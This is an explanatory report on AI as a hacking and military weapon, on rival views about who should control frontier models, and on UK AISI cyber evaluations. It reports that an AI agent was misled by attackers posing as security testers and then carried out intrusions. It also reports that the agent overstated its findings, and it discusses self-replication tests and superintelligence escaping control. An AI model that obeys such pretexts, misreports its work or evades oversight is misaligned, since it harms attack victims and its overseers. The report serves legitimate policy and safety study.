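# Advanced AI as a cyber and military weapon: how close the capability is and who could control it

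## How the debate moved to timing and control

People can use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a weapon to break into computers, fight wars, and gain or keep political power. For years researchers and officials argued over whether AI would ever do these things well enough to matter much. As of late 2026, they mostly argue over how near the capability is, who commands it, and whether it will be concentrated in a few states or firms. In 2018 a large group of specialists knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. Eight years later, in June 2026, the director of the CIA compared the best AI models to nuclear weapons.

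### The systems, and how an intrusion works

Most of the AI systems in this debate are general-purpose. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the Claude and GPT models of the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The same model can draft a letter, write a program and search other people's programs for flaws.

Developers train a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers until the model's answers are good. The finished numbers are the *model weights*, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*.

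An *agent* is an AI model that plans and carries out many steps by itself, using software tools such as a web browser or a command line. This means it can attempt a break-in as well as explain how one works. To stop misuse, developers rely on *safeguards*: refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tried, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. They also found that two models released six months apart differed forty-fold in the expert effort needed to get past their safeguards, so the protection can be worth having. But it depends on users reaching the model through its developer. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private computer faces no monitoring or account ban, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

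A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or in a network's set-up that an attacker can use, and an *exploit* is a working method of using that flaw to gain access or cause damage. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a vulnerability that existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. It let an outsider crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The exploit is the particular connection that causes the crash.

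Real intrusions usually string several such steps together. Suppose a manufacturer runs a website with a customer database behind it. The attacker first scans the company's internet-facing machines and lists the programs running on them. One web server has a flaw that lets an outsider make it send requests to machines inside the company's network that the outsider can't reach directly. The attacker writes an exploit, confirms that it works by making the server connect to a machine the attacker owns, and now has a foothold. From there the attacker searches configuration files for passwords and keys and tries them on other internal systems until one gives administrator access to the database. The attacker then adds a hidden account to return later.

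So far the company has probably noticed nothing. The damage depends on what the attacker wants. A spy copies the records and leaves, a criminal encrypts them and demands a ransom, and a saboteur looks for the computers that run the production line. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which an AI agent did most of the work, and it includes a counterpart to every step here except the ransom and the sabotage.

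### Three senses of "weapon"

The evidence on AI as a weapon is richest for hacking, because testers can measure it on simulated networks and attackers leave traces. AI is also becoming part of military systems, where it steers drones, recognises targets and helps commanders plan. A government, or a group that wants to become one, can also use AI to watch, persuade and deceive a population.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) divided threats in nearly the same way, into digital, physical and political security. Their physical category included terrorists with modified delivery drones as well as armies. Their political category was mostly about surveillance and propaganda, which they thought most worrying in authoritarian states. The present debate adds the fear that a small group not yet in power could use AI to seize it.

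Brundage and colleagues pointed out that the categories overlap, since a hacker who breaks into machinery does physical harm. The categories are still worth separating because they require different resources. A hacking tool is software, and its holder can copy it at almost no cost. A drone force also needs factories, explosives and people to launch it. For political power, the decisive resource may be the willingness of officials and soldiers to go along. Evidence that AI is formidable in one area therefore does not necessarily apply to the others.

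### Three senses of "control"

Disputes over who controls AI often confuse questions that have different answers. One is who has the legal authority to decide what a model may be used for. The US Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed over this. According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic had put frontier models on classified government networks, and talks broke down when the company refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

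Possessing a model is different from having authority over it. Anyone with the weights and the computers to run them can use the model, even if they stole the weights. A government may have full authority over a model on a company's servers but be unable to run it without the company's help.

Control also depends on whether the system does what its holder intends. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for abilities they would need to escape human control, such as copying themselves onto other computers. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although at that point the institute had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. It also matters whom the model obeys. In the 2025 espionage operation, the hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests, and it followed their instructions, contrary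 to its developer's intentions.

### 2014 to 2018: whether AI could be a weapon

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the older debate much of its vocabulary. Its chapter on "cognitive superpowers", which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises, listed six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world: hacking, strategy, social manipulation, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

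This picture differs from the current argument in two ways. The AI itself wielded the weapon, so the question of which state or firm should hold it hardly arose, and nobody knew when the danger would arrive. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes Bostrom comparing humanity to children playing with a bomb: "We have little idea when the detonation will occur". The excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* treats ordinary military AI as a source of accidents on the way to superintelligence, such as a drone firing on civilians, that start a public debate about regulation.

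*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected in a review of the book to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans mastery over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be like an elephant beside a mouse, with a far bigger brain than people but no control over them.

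The 2018 report considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and only its use by people against other people. Its 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They expected AI to make attacks cheaper and so remove the trade-off between how many people an attack reaches and how carefully it is tailored to them. A criminal could send a crude fraudulent email to a million people or a carefully researched one to a few. With automation, criminals could send the carefully researched kind in bulk too.

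Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack, and their offensive examples were experiments by security researchers. They added that an outsider may be unable to tell an AI's work from a person's or from simple automation. The best public test of machine hacking was a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which programs attacked one another while defending themselves. The winner did poorly when it later competed against human experts.

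Even then, some people were asking when rather than whether. In a survey the report cites, 62% of respondents at a large hacking conference expected attackers to use AI within a year. Admiral Mike Rogers, then head of the National Security Agency, told one of its authors, "It is not the if, it's only the when to me." But these were forecasts, and a reader in 2018 could reasonably have set them aside.

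### 2025 and 2026: when, and in whose hands

By 2025 the debate could draw on measurements. The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model able to complete a task that normally requires ten years' experience. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The case settled the narrow question of whether a state would use an AI agent to carry out real attacks.

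On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to release to the public. Instead, it gave a chosen group access for defensive work. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with roughly 40 more organisations that maintain critical software. Eight years earlier, Brundage and colleagues had suggested studying a similar arrangement, which they called central access licensing.

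The reaction to Anthropic's new model shows that the debate had moved to timing and control. On timing, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who estimated that it would be "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up in finding bugs. On control, the journalist Kelsey Piper remarked that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known piece of software, and Platformer's columnist added that thieves now had much more reason to try to steal Anthropic's weights. Platformer also raised the older suspicion that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous, but most of the experts it consulted treated the capability as real.

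Anthropic meanwhile made general release conditional on stronger safeguards. In a later update on the project, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had protections strong enough to release such a model generally. By 6 October 2026 it was offering its most capable models, with fewer blocks, to security professionals who qualified for one of three tiers of access.

In June 2026, Cilluffo reported in *Director's note* that Anthropic had also warned that AI able to build itself "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" and had proposed a global agreement on how development might be slowed.

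### Ratcliffe's comparison

CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026) records a speech that John Ratcliffe, the agency's director, gave in Washington on 30 June 2026, mostly about buying and using technology faster. The CIA had needed up to 24 months to acquire a new product and at least nine more to check its security; Ratcliffe wanted most purchases done within six months. He described a reorganisation that gave the agency a "sword", its cyber intelligence centre, and a "shield", a directorate for protecting its own systems. He also cited press estimates that a Russian recruit reaching the front in Ukraine lived 20 to 35 minutes, and put much of this down to cheap drones.

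In one famous sentence, Ratcliffe said that he and the president's security and economic advisers had agreed in conversations that it "would not be misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He did not name a model or an attack. He then said that he could not predict how fast AI would advance, and that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach. He took the technology's power for granted and concluded that America must master it before its adversaries do.

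The remark helps show how senior American officials had come to think about who should control AI, but it is poor evidence of how much damage AI can do. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, interpreted it as a tacit defence of the administration's hard line on releases, which had included an export order on 12 June that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. If a model is like a nuclear weapon, it seems natural for the state to decide who may have it.

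The comparison with a warhead is weakest on this point. A warhead needs rare material and has no everyday use, whereas model weights are a file, and an attacker and an engineer repairing the software use the same skill to find a flaw. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that outsiders often reproduced new AI algorithms within days or weeks, and that limiting their spread would be hard. Ratcliffe himself complained that adversaries were working to steal American advances. His speech also left out one of the three senses of "weapon", the use of AI by a government against its own citizens or by a faction against its government.

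### What remains of the sceptics' case

Two of the older reasons for doubt are gone. There are now documented attacks, and machines no longer lose to human experts as the DARPA winner did. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The doubt about autonomy has lessened but not disappeared. In the 2025 operation, people chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take. Most of the tools were ordinary ones that any security tester can download. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important finds, so the hackers had to check its results. Mythos Preview weakened part of this objection a few months later, when it found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human steering. But finding flaws in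 code is only one stage of an intrusion, and mistakes have more serious consequences for an attacker inside a defended network than for a researcher.

Suspicion of the source is also reasonably well founded, because much of the early evidence came from a company that sells the models it warns about and could see only how people used its own models. Findings from government testers, and vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers have confirmed and patched, therefore deserve extra weight. Because maintainers did patch such vulnerabilities, doubts about the company are a weak reason to dismiss the capability.

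Davis's objection has held up best. Nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 shows that great skill at hacking, or at any other mental task, turns into power over rivals who have armies, money and AI of their own. Bostrom called such power a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning superiority great enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose. Whether AI could give anyone this advantage is still an open question, and this part of the debate has not moved on to timing and control.

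## Four views on who should hold the capability

People who agree that AI is becoming a weapon still disagree about who should have it. Some favor the state, some the companies that build it, and some as many people as possible. Others want nobody to build the most powerful versions yet. Few people hold any of these views without exceptions. Anthropic's chief executive wants the government to be able to block his company's products, and a detailed proposal for a worldwide ban would let people keep using today's models. The camps differ most over what to do when no law applies and the evidence is unclear.

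### The state should hold it

The Pentagon argues that it is undemocratic for an AI company to set its own limits on military use. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) reports how Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made this case in February during the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions. He argued that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, and agencies write the detailed rules, so a company that adds its own restrictions is making policy that nobody voted for. Michael still accepted limits. He pointed to existing laws on surveillance and the department's own rules on autonomy, and said he wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications".

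He also had a practical objection. According to Pirate Wires, he told Anthropic's negotiators that he couldn't know every exception a department of three million people might need. In public, he gave the example of a drone swarm approaching a base too fast for people to react. He thought the department's own rules should govern what the defenders may do. In a January memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, had ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. In the same memorandum, the department accepted that going too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not do quite what people intend. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael wanted identical terms with every leading company because he needed redundancy.

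Noah Smith, who writes about economics, reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 from a more general premise. In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, an essay for his newsletter that Asia Times republished, he argued roughly as follows:

1. A state can make and enforce laws only if no private group can defeat it by force.
2. Frontier AI will probably become as powerful as a nuclear weapon, or more so.
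3. A company with full control of such a system could defy the state.

Conclusion: the state must have the final say over frontier AI, and companies should accept this.

American law already lets citizens own guns but not tanks with working cannons. Smith is a friend of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and dislikes the administration's methods, but he thinks the point holds whoever is in office. He argues that if a few companies each controlled a superintelligence, their heads would be warlords and every government would be subject to them. He draws on Ben Thompson's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in Stratechery, which argued that the United States would have every reason to destroy a private company that built nuclear weapons and then dictated terms to the military. Thompson granted that current models do not rival the armed forces, but his argument is about where they are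 heading.

The argument partly rests on a prediction that states would try to seize such a weapon. They probably would, but that doesn't show they would use it well. The first premise also doesn't justify everything the Pentagon asks for, because a state can keep its monopoly on force by licensing and inspecting a weapon's makers, without being free to use the weapon for everything the law allows. Smith quotes an objection from the policy writer Dean Ball, who agreed that the military probably shouldn't accept policy limits from a contractor. Ball thought the military should have responded by cancelling the contract, and that threatening to ruin the company was an attack on private property.

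Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the state to go further. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he argues that the companies' owners either believe they are building something that could kill everyone or are lying about it to raise money, and that the public can't see inside the companies to find out which. He calls this "a sovereignty question" and says the people should take the companies without compensation, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He also objects to rules the industry drafts for itself, and complains that a bill Anthropic was promoting would have regulators step in only above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

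Ackerman and the Pentagon both want state control of the models, but the Pentagon wants authority over their use, while Ackerman wants the state to own them. He is also alarmed that the AI industry is embedding itself in what he calls the Security State, which is more or less what the January memorandum set out to achieve. But nationalisation under the present government would put the models in the hands of the officials he distrusts. Both positions therefore depend on voters, courts and legislators being able to restrain the state once it has the weapon.

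### Developers should hold it, within limits

Anthropic has argued at most length for leaving the capability with its developers. Its position has at least four premises:

1. The people who build frontier models learn what the models can do sooner than officials do.
2. A developer that keeps the weights can release a model in stages, watch how people use it, and withdraw it.
3. The law lags behind the technology, so some dangerous uses are still legal.
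4. If companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on.

On this view, companies should keep building and holding frontier models and may refuse some uses, while the law gives government the power to block dangerous releases.

Outsiders accept the first premise. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that insight into the models is mainly confined to the leading companies. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. But the same expertise makes the companies geopolitical powers in their own right, and Segal thinks a company with superintelligence could use it to seize power.

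Under staged access, a developer sells different versions of one model to different customers. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block help with hacking, and gave vetted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the filters removed. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that no developer can make a model impossible to trick. It tries instead to make each trick either narrow in scope or hard to find, and keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate. When the export order came later that month, Anthropic was able to disable both models for everyone, which nobody could do with downloaded weights.

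Developers and the Pentagon mainly disagree about the third premise. A right to refuse unlawful orders would be uncontroversial, but Anthropic also claims a right to refuse some lawful ones. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) gives the example of the US government recording every conversation held in public, which would probably be constitutional. This hardly mattered when nobody could sift through the recordings, but AI could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He also worries about having too few "fingers on the button", because human soldiers may refuse an illegal order, whereas a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

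Anthropic justified its two exceptions by saying that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also accepted that the department was free to choose other contractors. On this view, the company controls its own product but has no veto over military operations. That distinction is fair as long as other suppliers are about as good, but it weakens if one company has a long lead.

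Amodei lists AI companies among those who might seize power with AI, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. He ranks them fourth in severity, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or to companies. He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they fly.

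Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the proposal published alongside the essay, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Outside evaluators would review each developer's tests, and the government could block a model over any of four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. The company also wants safeguards to prevent officials from misusing this power.

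A company selling a weapon is a poor judge of who should have it, as Amodei partly concedes. The filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, so a competitor can save money by dropping them, and he concludes that voluntary restraint won't hold across the industry. He also thinks AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps soon, and would then accept harsher rules. This puts him closer to Smith than their quarrel in early 2026 suggests, although they differ a good deal over timing.

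### It should be spread widely

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a full case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Their argument runs like this:

1. A technology changes the world as people adopt it, and adoption is slow even when invention is fast.
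2. Defenders can use the same tools as attackers, often to better effect.
3. Keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same few systems.
4. The attempt would probably fail, because the know-how is widespread and the cost of building a model of given ability keeps falling.

Conclusion: governments should let AI spread, and should work on making society able to withstand its misuse.

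Narayanan and Kapoor model their first premise on electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rebuilt the factory around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and government offices to adopt AI at least as slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators oversee them. This would give people time to notice problems and correct them. Like Ernest Davis, they also distinguish intelligence from power, since people can withhold the means to act from an intelligent system.

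They doubt that a developer's safeguards can do much to prevent misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because what makes the email harmful, such as the link and the list of victims, is outside the text. Mail filters and browsers are better placed to stop the fraud. In hacking, a software company can run an automated bug-finder on its own code before attackers can examine the release. Official restrictions on these tools would take them away from defenders who obey the rules but not from attackers who ignore them.

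The third premise matters most politically. Narayanan and Kapoor call restriction "nonproliferation" and think it is brittle, because if everyone relies on three or four guarded models, one theft or shared flaw exposes everyone at once, and society will have had no practice in coping. Defenders of open weights made a similar argument earlier. A 2023 statement organised by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect the public "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in a 2024 letter that wide access would let large institutions use AI to hold small bad actors in check.

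Smith thinks AI should be licensed because it is a weapon, but *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, from the American gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, argues that citizens should have it for the same reason. It also urges readers to resist the idea that governments were always going to regulate AI. The weapon analogy has some force if the danger is an overbearing state. It doesn't help much with Smith's example of an angry teenager who asks an agent to order a lethal virus from a laboratory, since other people's copies of the model would not stop the virus.

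Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their position. They stressed in a September 2025 guide to their argument that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. That November they published a list of points on which they agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. One was that AI able to match people at almost everything would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it soon. Their case therefore depends on timing more than its title suggests. Zuckerberg has also shifted his position, writing in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

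The argument has two gaps when applied to weapons. First, *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly excludes military AI because much of it is secret and its dynamics are different. Second, institutions adopt AI slowly largely because they have procedures, regulators and a fear of mistakes, none of which need hold back a criminal. Amodei replied to the slow-adoption argument when writing about jobs. He agreed that many organisations would take years to adopt AI, but thought this would "merely buy us time" because start-ups would overtake the slow ones. His reply seems stronger for hacking gangs than for hospitals, and weaker for armies, which must also buy equipment and train people.

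### Nobody should hold it yet

The fourth view is that no one can safely own the capability. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms all people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, along with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama.

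The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, supplies the longer argument. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, set it out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025):

1. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence and could succeed.
2. Developers grow a model by training it, and cannot choose or check what it ends up pursuing.
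3. A superintelligence with aims of its own could defeat humanity, and nobody would get a second try.
4. No company or country will stop alone while its rivals continue.

Conclusion: states should agree to prohibit superintelligence, and should enforce the ban everywhere.

If the second and third premises are true, it doesn't matter much whether a democracy, a careful company or an open project builds the system, because the builder could not control it and so could not use it as a weapon. Someone who doubts the second premise can still support a pause for other reasons. The 2025 statement also lists the loss of freedom and the economic redundancy of most people among its concerns, and it requires public consent as well as safety.

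Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitors runs down to a hundredth of that size. Anthropic's proposed rules would first apply at ten times the size where this ban begins. Members would register and inspect all but the smallest clusters of AI chips, and would stop research that makes dangerous models cheaper to build. People could keep using existing models. The drafters think the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that better training methods could undermine the limits.

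Amodei calls the idea of stopping "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, the rewards are enormous, and nobody has a way to make authoritarian governments comply. He proposes to deny China advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully. But he also describes chips and chipmaking machines as the greatest bottleneck in AI, and MIRI's plan relies on the same bottleneck. If chips are scarce and traceable enough for export controls to work, inspectors could count them too. The remaining disagreement is about whether China and the United States would ever let inspectors in.

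Some versions of this view are less drastic. According to Tech Defused, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the 2025 statement, argued in a newspaper column that the June order against Anthropic's models supports the case for a licensing system. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that a government willing to block a model over its hacking ability could also forbid companies from fully automating AI research.

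Of the four views, this one deals least with the weapons that already exist. A ban on superintelligence would leave current hacking models with whoever has them now, so its supporters still need one of the other three answers for those models. A worldwide limit on chips would also need enforcers, which would give some governments a great deal of power over everyone else's computers, even if nobody held superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

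### The questions of fact behind the disagreement

This dispute is partly about values. Michael would object to a company's veto even if the models were weak, and Ackerman would distrust the owners even if they were competent. But much of the dispute depends on seven questions that evidence can at least partly answer. How close is AI to being one of the most powerful weapons? Does it help attackers or defenders more, for the same effort? How long does a lead last before others catch up? Could a lead be decisive, in Bostrom's sense? Will the systems obey whoever holds them? Can courts, legislatures, soldiers and voters stop a government or company from turning AI on its own society? And can states enforce an agreement to hold back?

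The table gives the answer that each view needs. Where a view would survive either answer, the entry says that little depends on it.

| Question | The state | Developers, within limits | Spread widely | Nobody yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness | Near enough that the state must settle control now | Within a few years, though not yet comparable to nuclear material | Far enough off for society to adapt | Possibly near, so a ban can't wait for certainty |
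| Attack against defence | Attackers gain more, which justifies licensing | Defenders can keep up in hacking if they get access first | Defenders gain at least as much | Little depends on it |
| Length of the lead | Little depends on it for authority at home | Long enough to release in stages and to spend some time on caution | Short, so restriction achieves little | Short enough that one country's pause would fail |
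| Decisiveness | AI could rival an army (Smith); the Pentagon's case needs less | A lead of a few years could decide a war | No, because power needs more than intelligence | Yes, but the AI itself would win |
| Obedience | Models follow lawful orders well enough to use | Imperfect, but developers can improve it as they go | Ordinary controls around the model are enough | No one can make a superintelligence obey |
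| Domestic checks | Strong enough to restrain the state that holds it | Too weak at present, so a company's refusal adds protection | Too weak to restrain any monopoly, public or private | Little depends on it if the system obeys nobody |
| Enforceable agreements | Little depends on them | Workable among democracies, mostly not with rivals | Unworkable, or too intrusive to accept | Workable between the United States and China |

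## AI hacking in controlled tests

Some of the best evidence on how close AI is to being a powerful weapon comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023 and often gets access to them before release. During 2026, both of its main kinds of test became too easy for the models.

### Measuring ability in hours of expert work

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the simpler kind. The institute has a suite of self-contained hacking tasks, each labelled with the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. A model attempts every task and generally succeeds less often on longer ones. Its *time horizon* is the task length at which it still succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September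 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. This is the time a human expert would need, and the model itself may be faster or slower.

AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so the cap limits how long it can work. The cap probably lowers every score. It probably also hides some of the growth, because recent models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones did.

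AISI then takes the most capable model at each date and fits an exponential curve to the horizons:

T(t) = T₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here T₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. Taking logarithms gives log₂ T = log₂ T₀ + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d, so we can estimate the doubling time from the slope of the points. Reaching a horizon of T takes d × log₂(T/T₀) months from the start.

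In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, and the longest task in the suite is 12 hours. Reaching 12 hours would require a 45-fold increase, or about 5.5 doublings, which would take 44 months at the old rate and 26 at the new one.

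| Horizon reached | Doublings from 16 minutes | Months if d = 8 | Months if d = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.9 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 hours | 3.9 | 31 | 18 |
| 12 hours | 5.5 | 44 | 26 |
| 40 hours | 7.2 | 58 | 34 |

Counting from Sonnet 4.5's release, even the faster curve would not reach 12 hours until late 2027. But by spring 2026, models could solve nearly every task in the suite. Six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the cap. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

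This success also means that nobody can now compute a horizon from the suite. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, testers need to see it fail more often as tasks get longer. If it solves nearly everything, they learn only that this length is beyond their longest tasks. AISI could estimate horizons for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 only with the cap in place, and even then the upper error bars were very large. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but getting a reliable timing for each one would mean paying experts to work on it for days or weeks.

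The doubling times describe the period up to early 2026 fairly reliably. When AISI left out any single model, its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures horizons on software tasks in general, imply 4.2 months for the same period. The evidence is weakest at the top of the scale, which depends on six tasks with few human timings. If experts overestimated how long every task takes by the same factor, the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would not change. The doubling time would be distorted only if that factor grew with task length, which is hard to rule out with so few timings for the longest tasks.

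### Ranges without defenders

AISI builds *cyber ranges* to test whether a model can carry an intrusion through all its steps, which a suite of separate tasks does not test. These are simulated computer networks that the model attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates an attack on a small company. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones and ends when the model extracts sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

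AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With samples this small, the difference between the two versions could fairly easily be due to chance, but the later version also solved another range that the earlier one had failed to finish.

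That range was "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery. The later version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version's failure revealed little about its ability to carry out industrial sabotage, because it got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers and never properly tackled the machinery.

Scores on a range change abruptly because each attack is a long chain of steps. As a rough model, suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt. A model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish three times in ten, and one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would finish six times in ten. In real attempts, a model can back up and try again, so it can finish as often with lower reliability per step. But a modest gain in reliability can still turn a model that nearly always fails into one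 that usually succeeds, so it is hard to predict range results from earlier ones.

GPT-5.5 also solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Some sceptics had argued that Anthropic must have been exaggerating about Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of hacking benchmarks and no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined this argument in its June 2026 review of the public evidence on Anthropic's model. AISI's result supports the claim that the two models have similar hacking ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is trivial, because two companies having a dangerous model is no more reassuring than one having it. The absence of a catastrophe is relevant, but it also depends on safeguards and on what attackers choose to do.

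These networks were easy targets, which was the better reason for caution in the spring. They had no defenders and little defensive software, the attacker started with access to the network, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a separate set of open test networks, produced similar results in June. The models tested could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks, including some that required going further into a network after the initial break-in, but they were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

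### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on defending computer systems, helped review the design. The network has separate zones for the company's offices, for managing its systems and for research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the fullest account.

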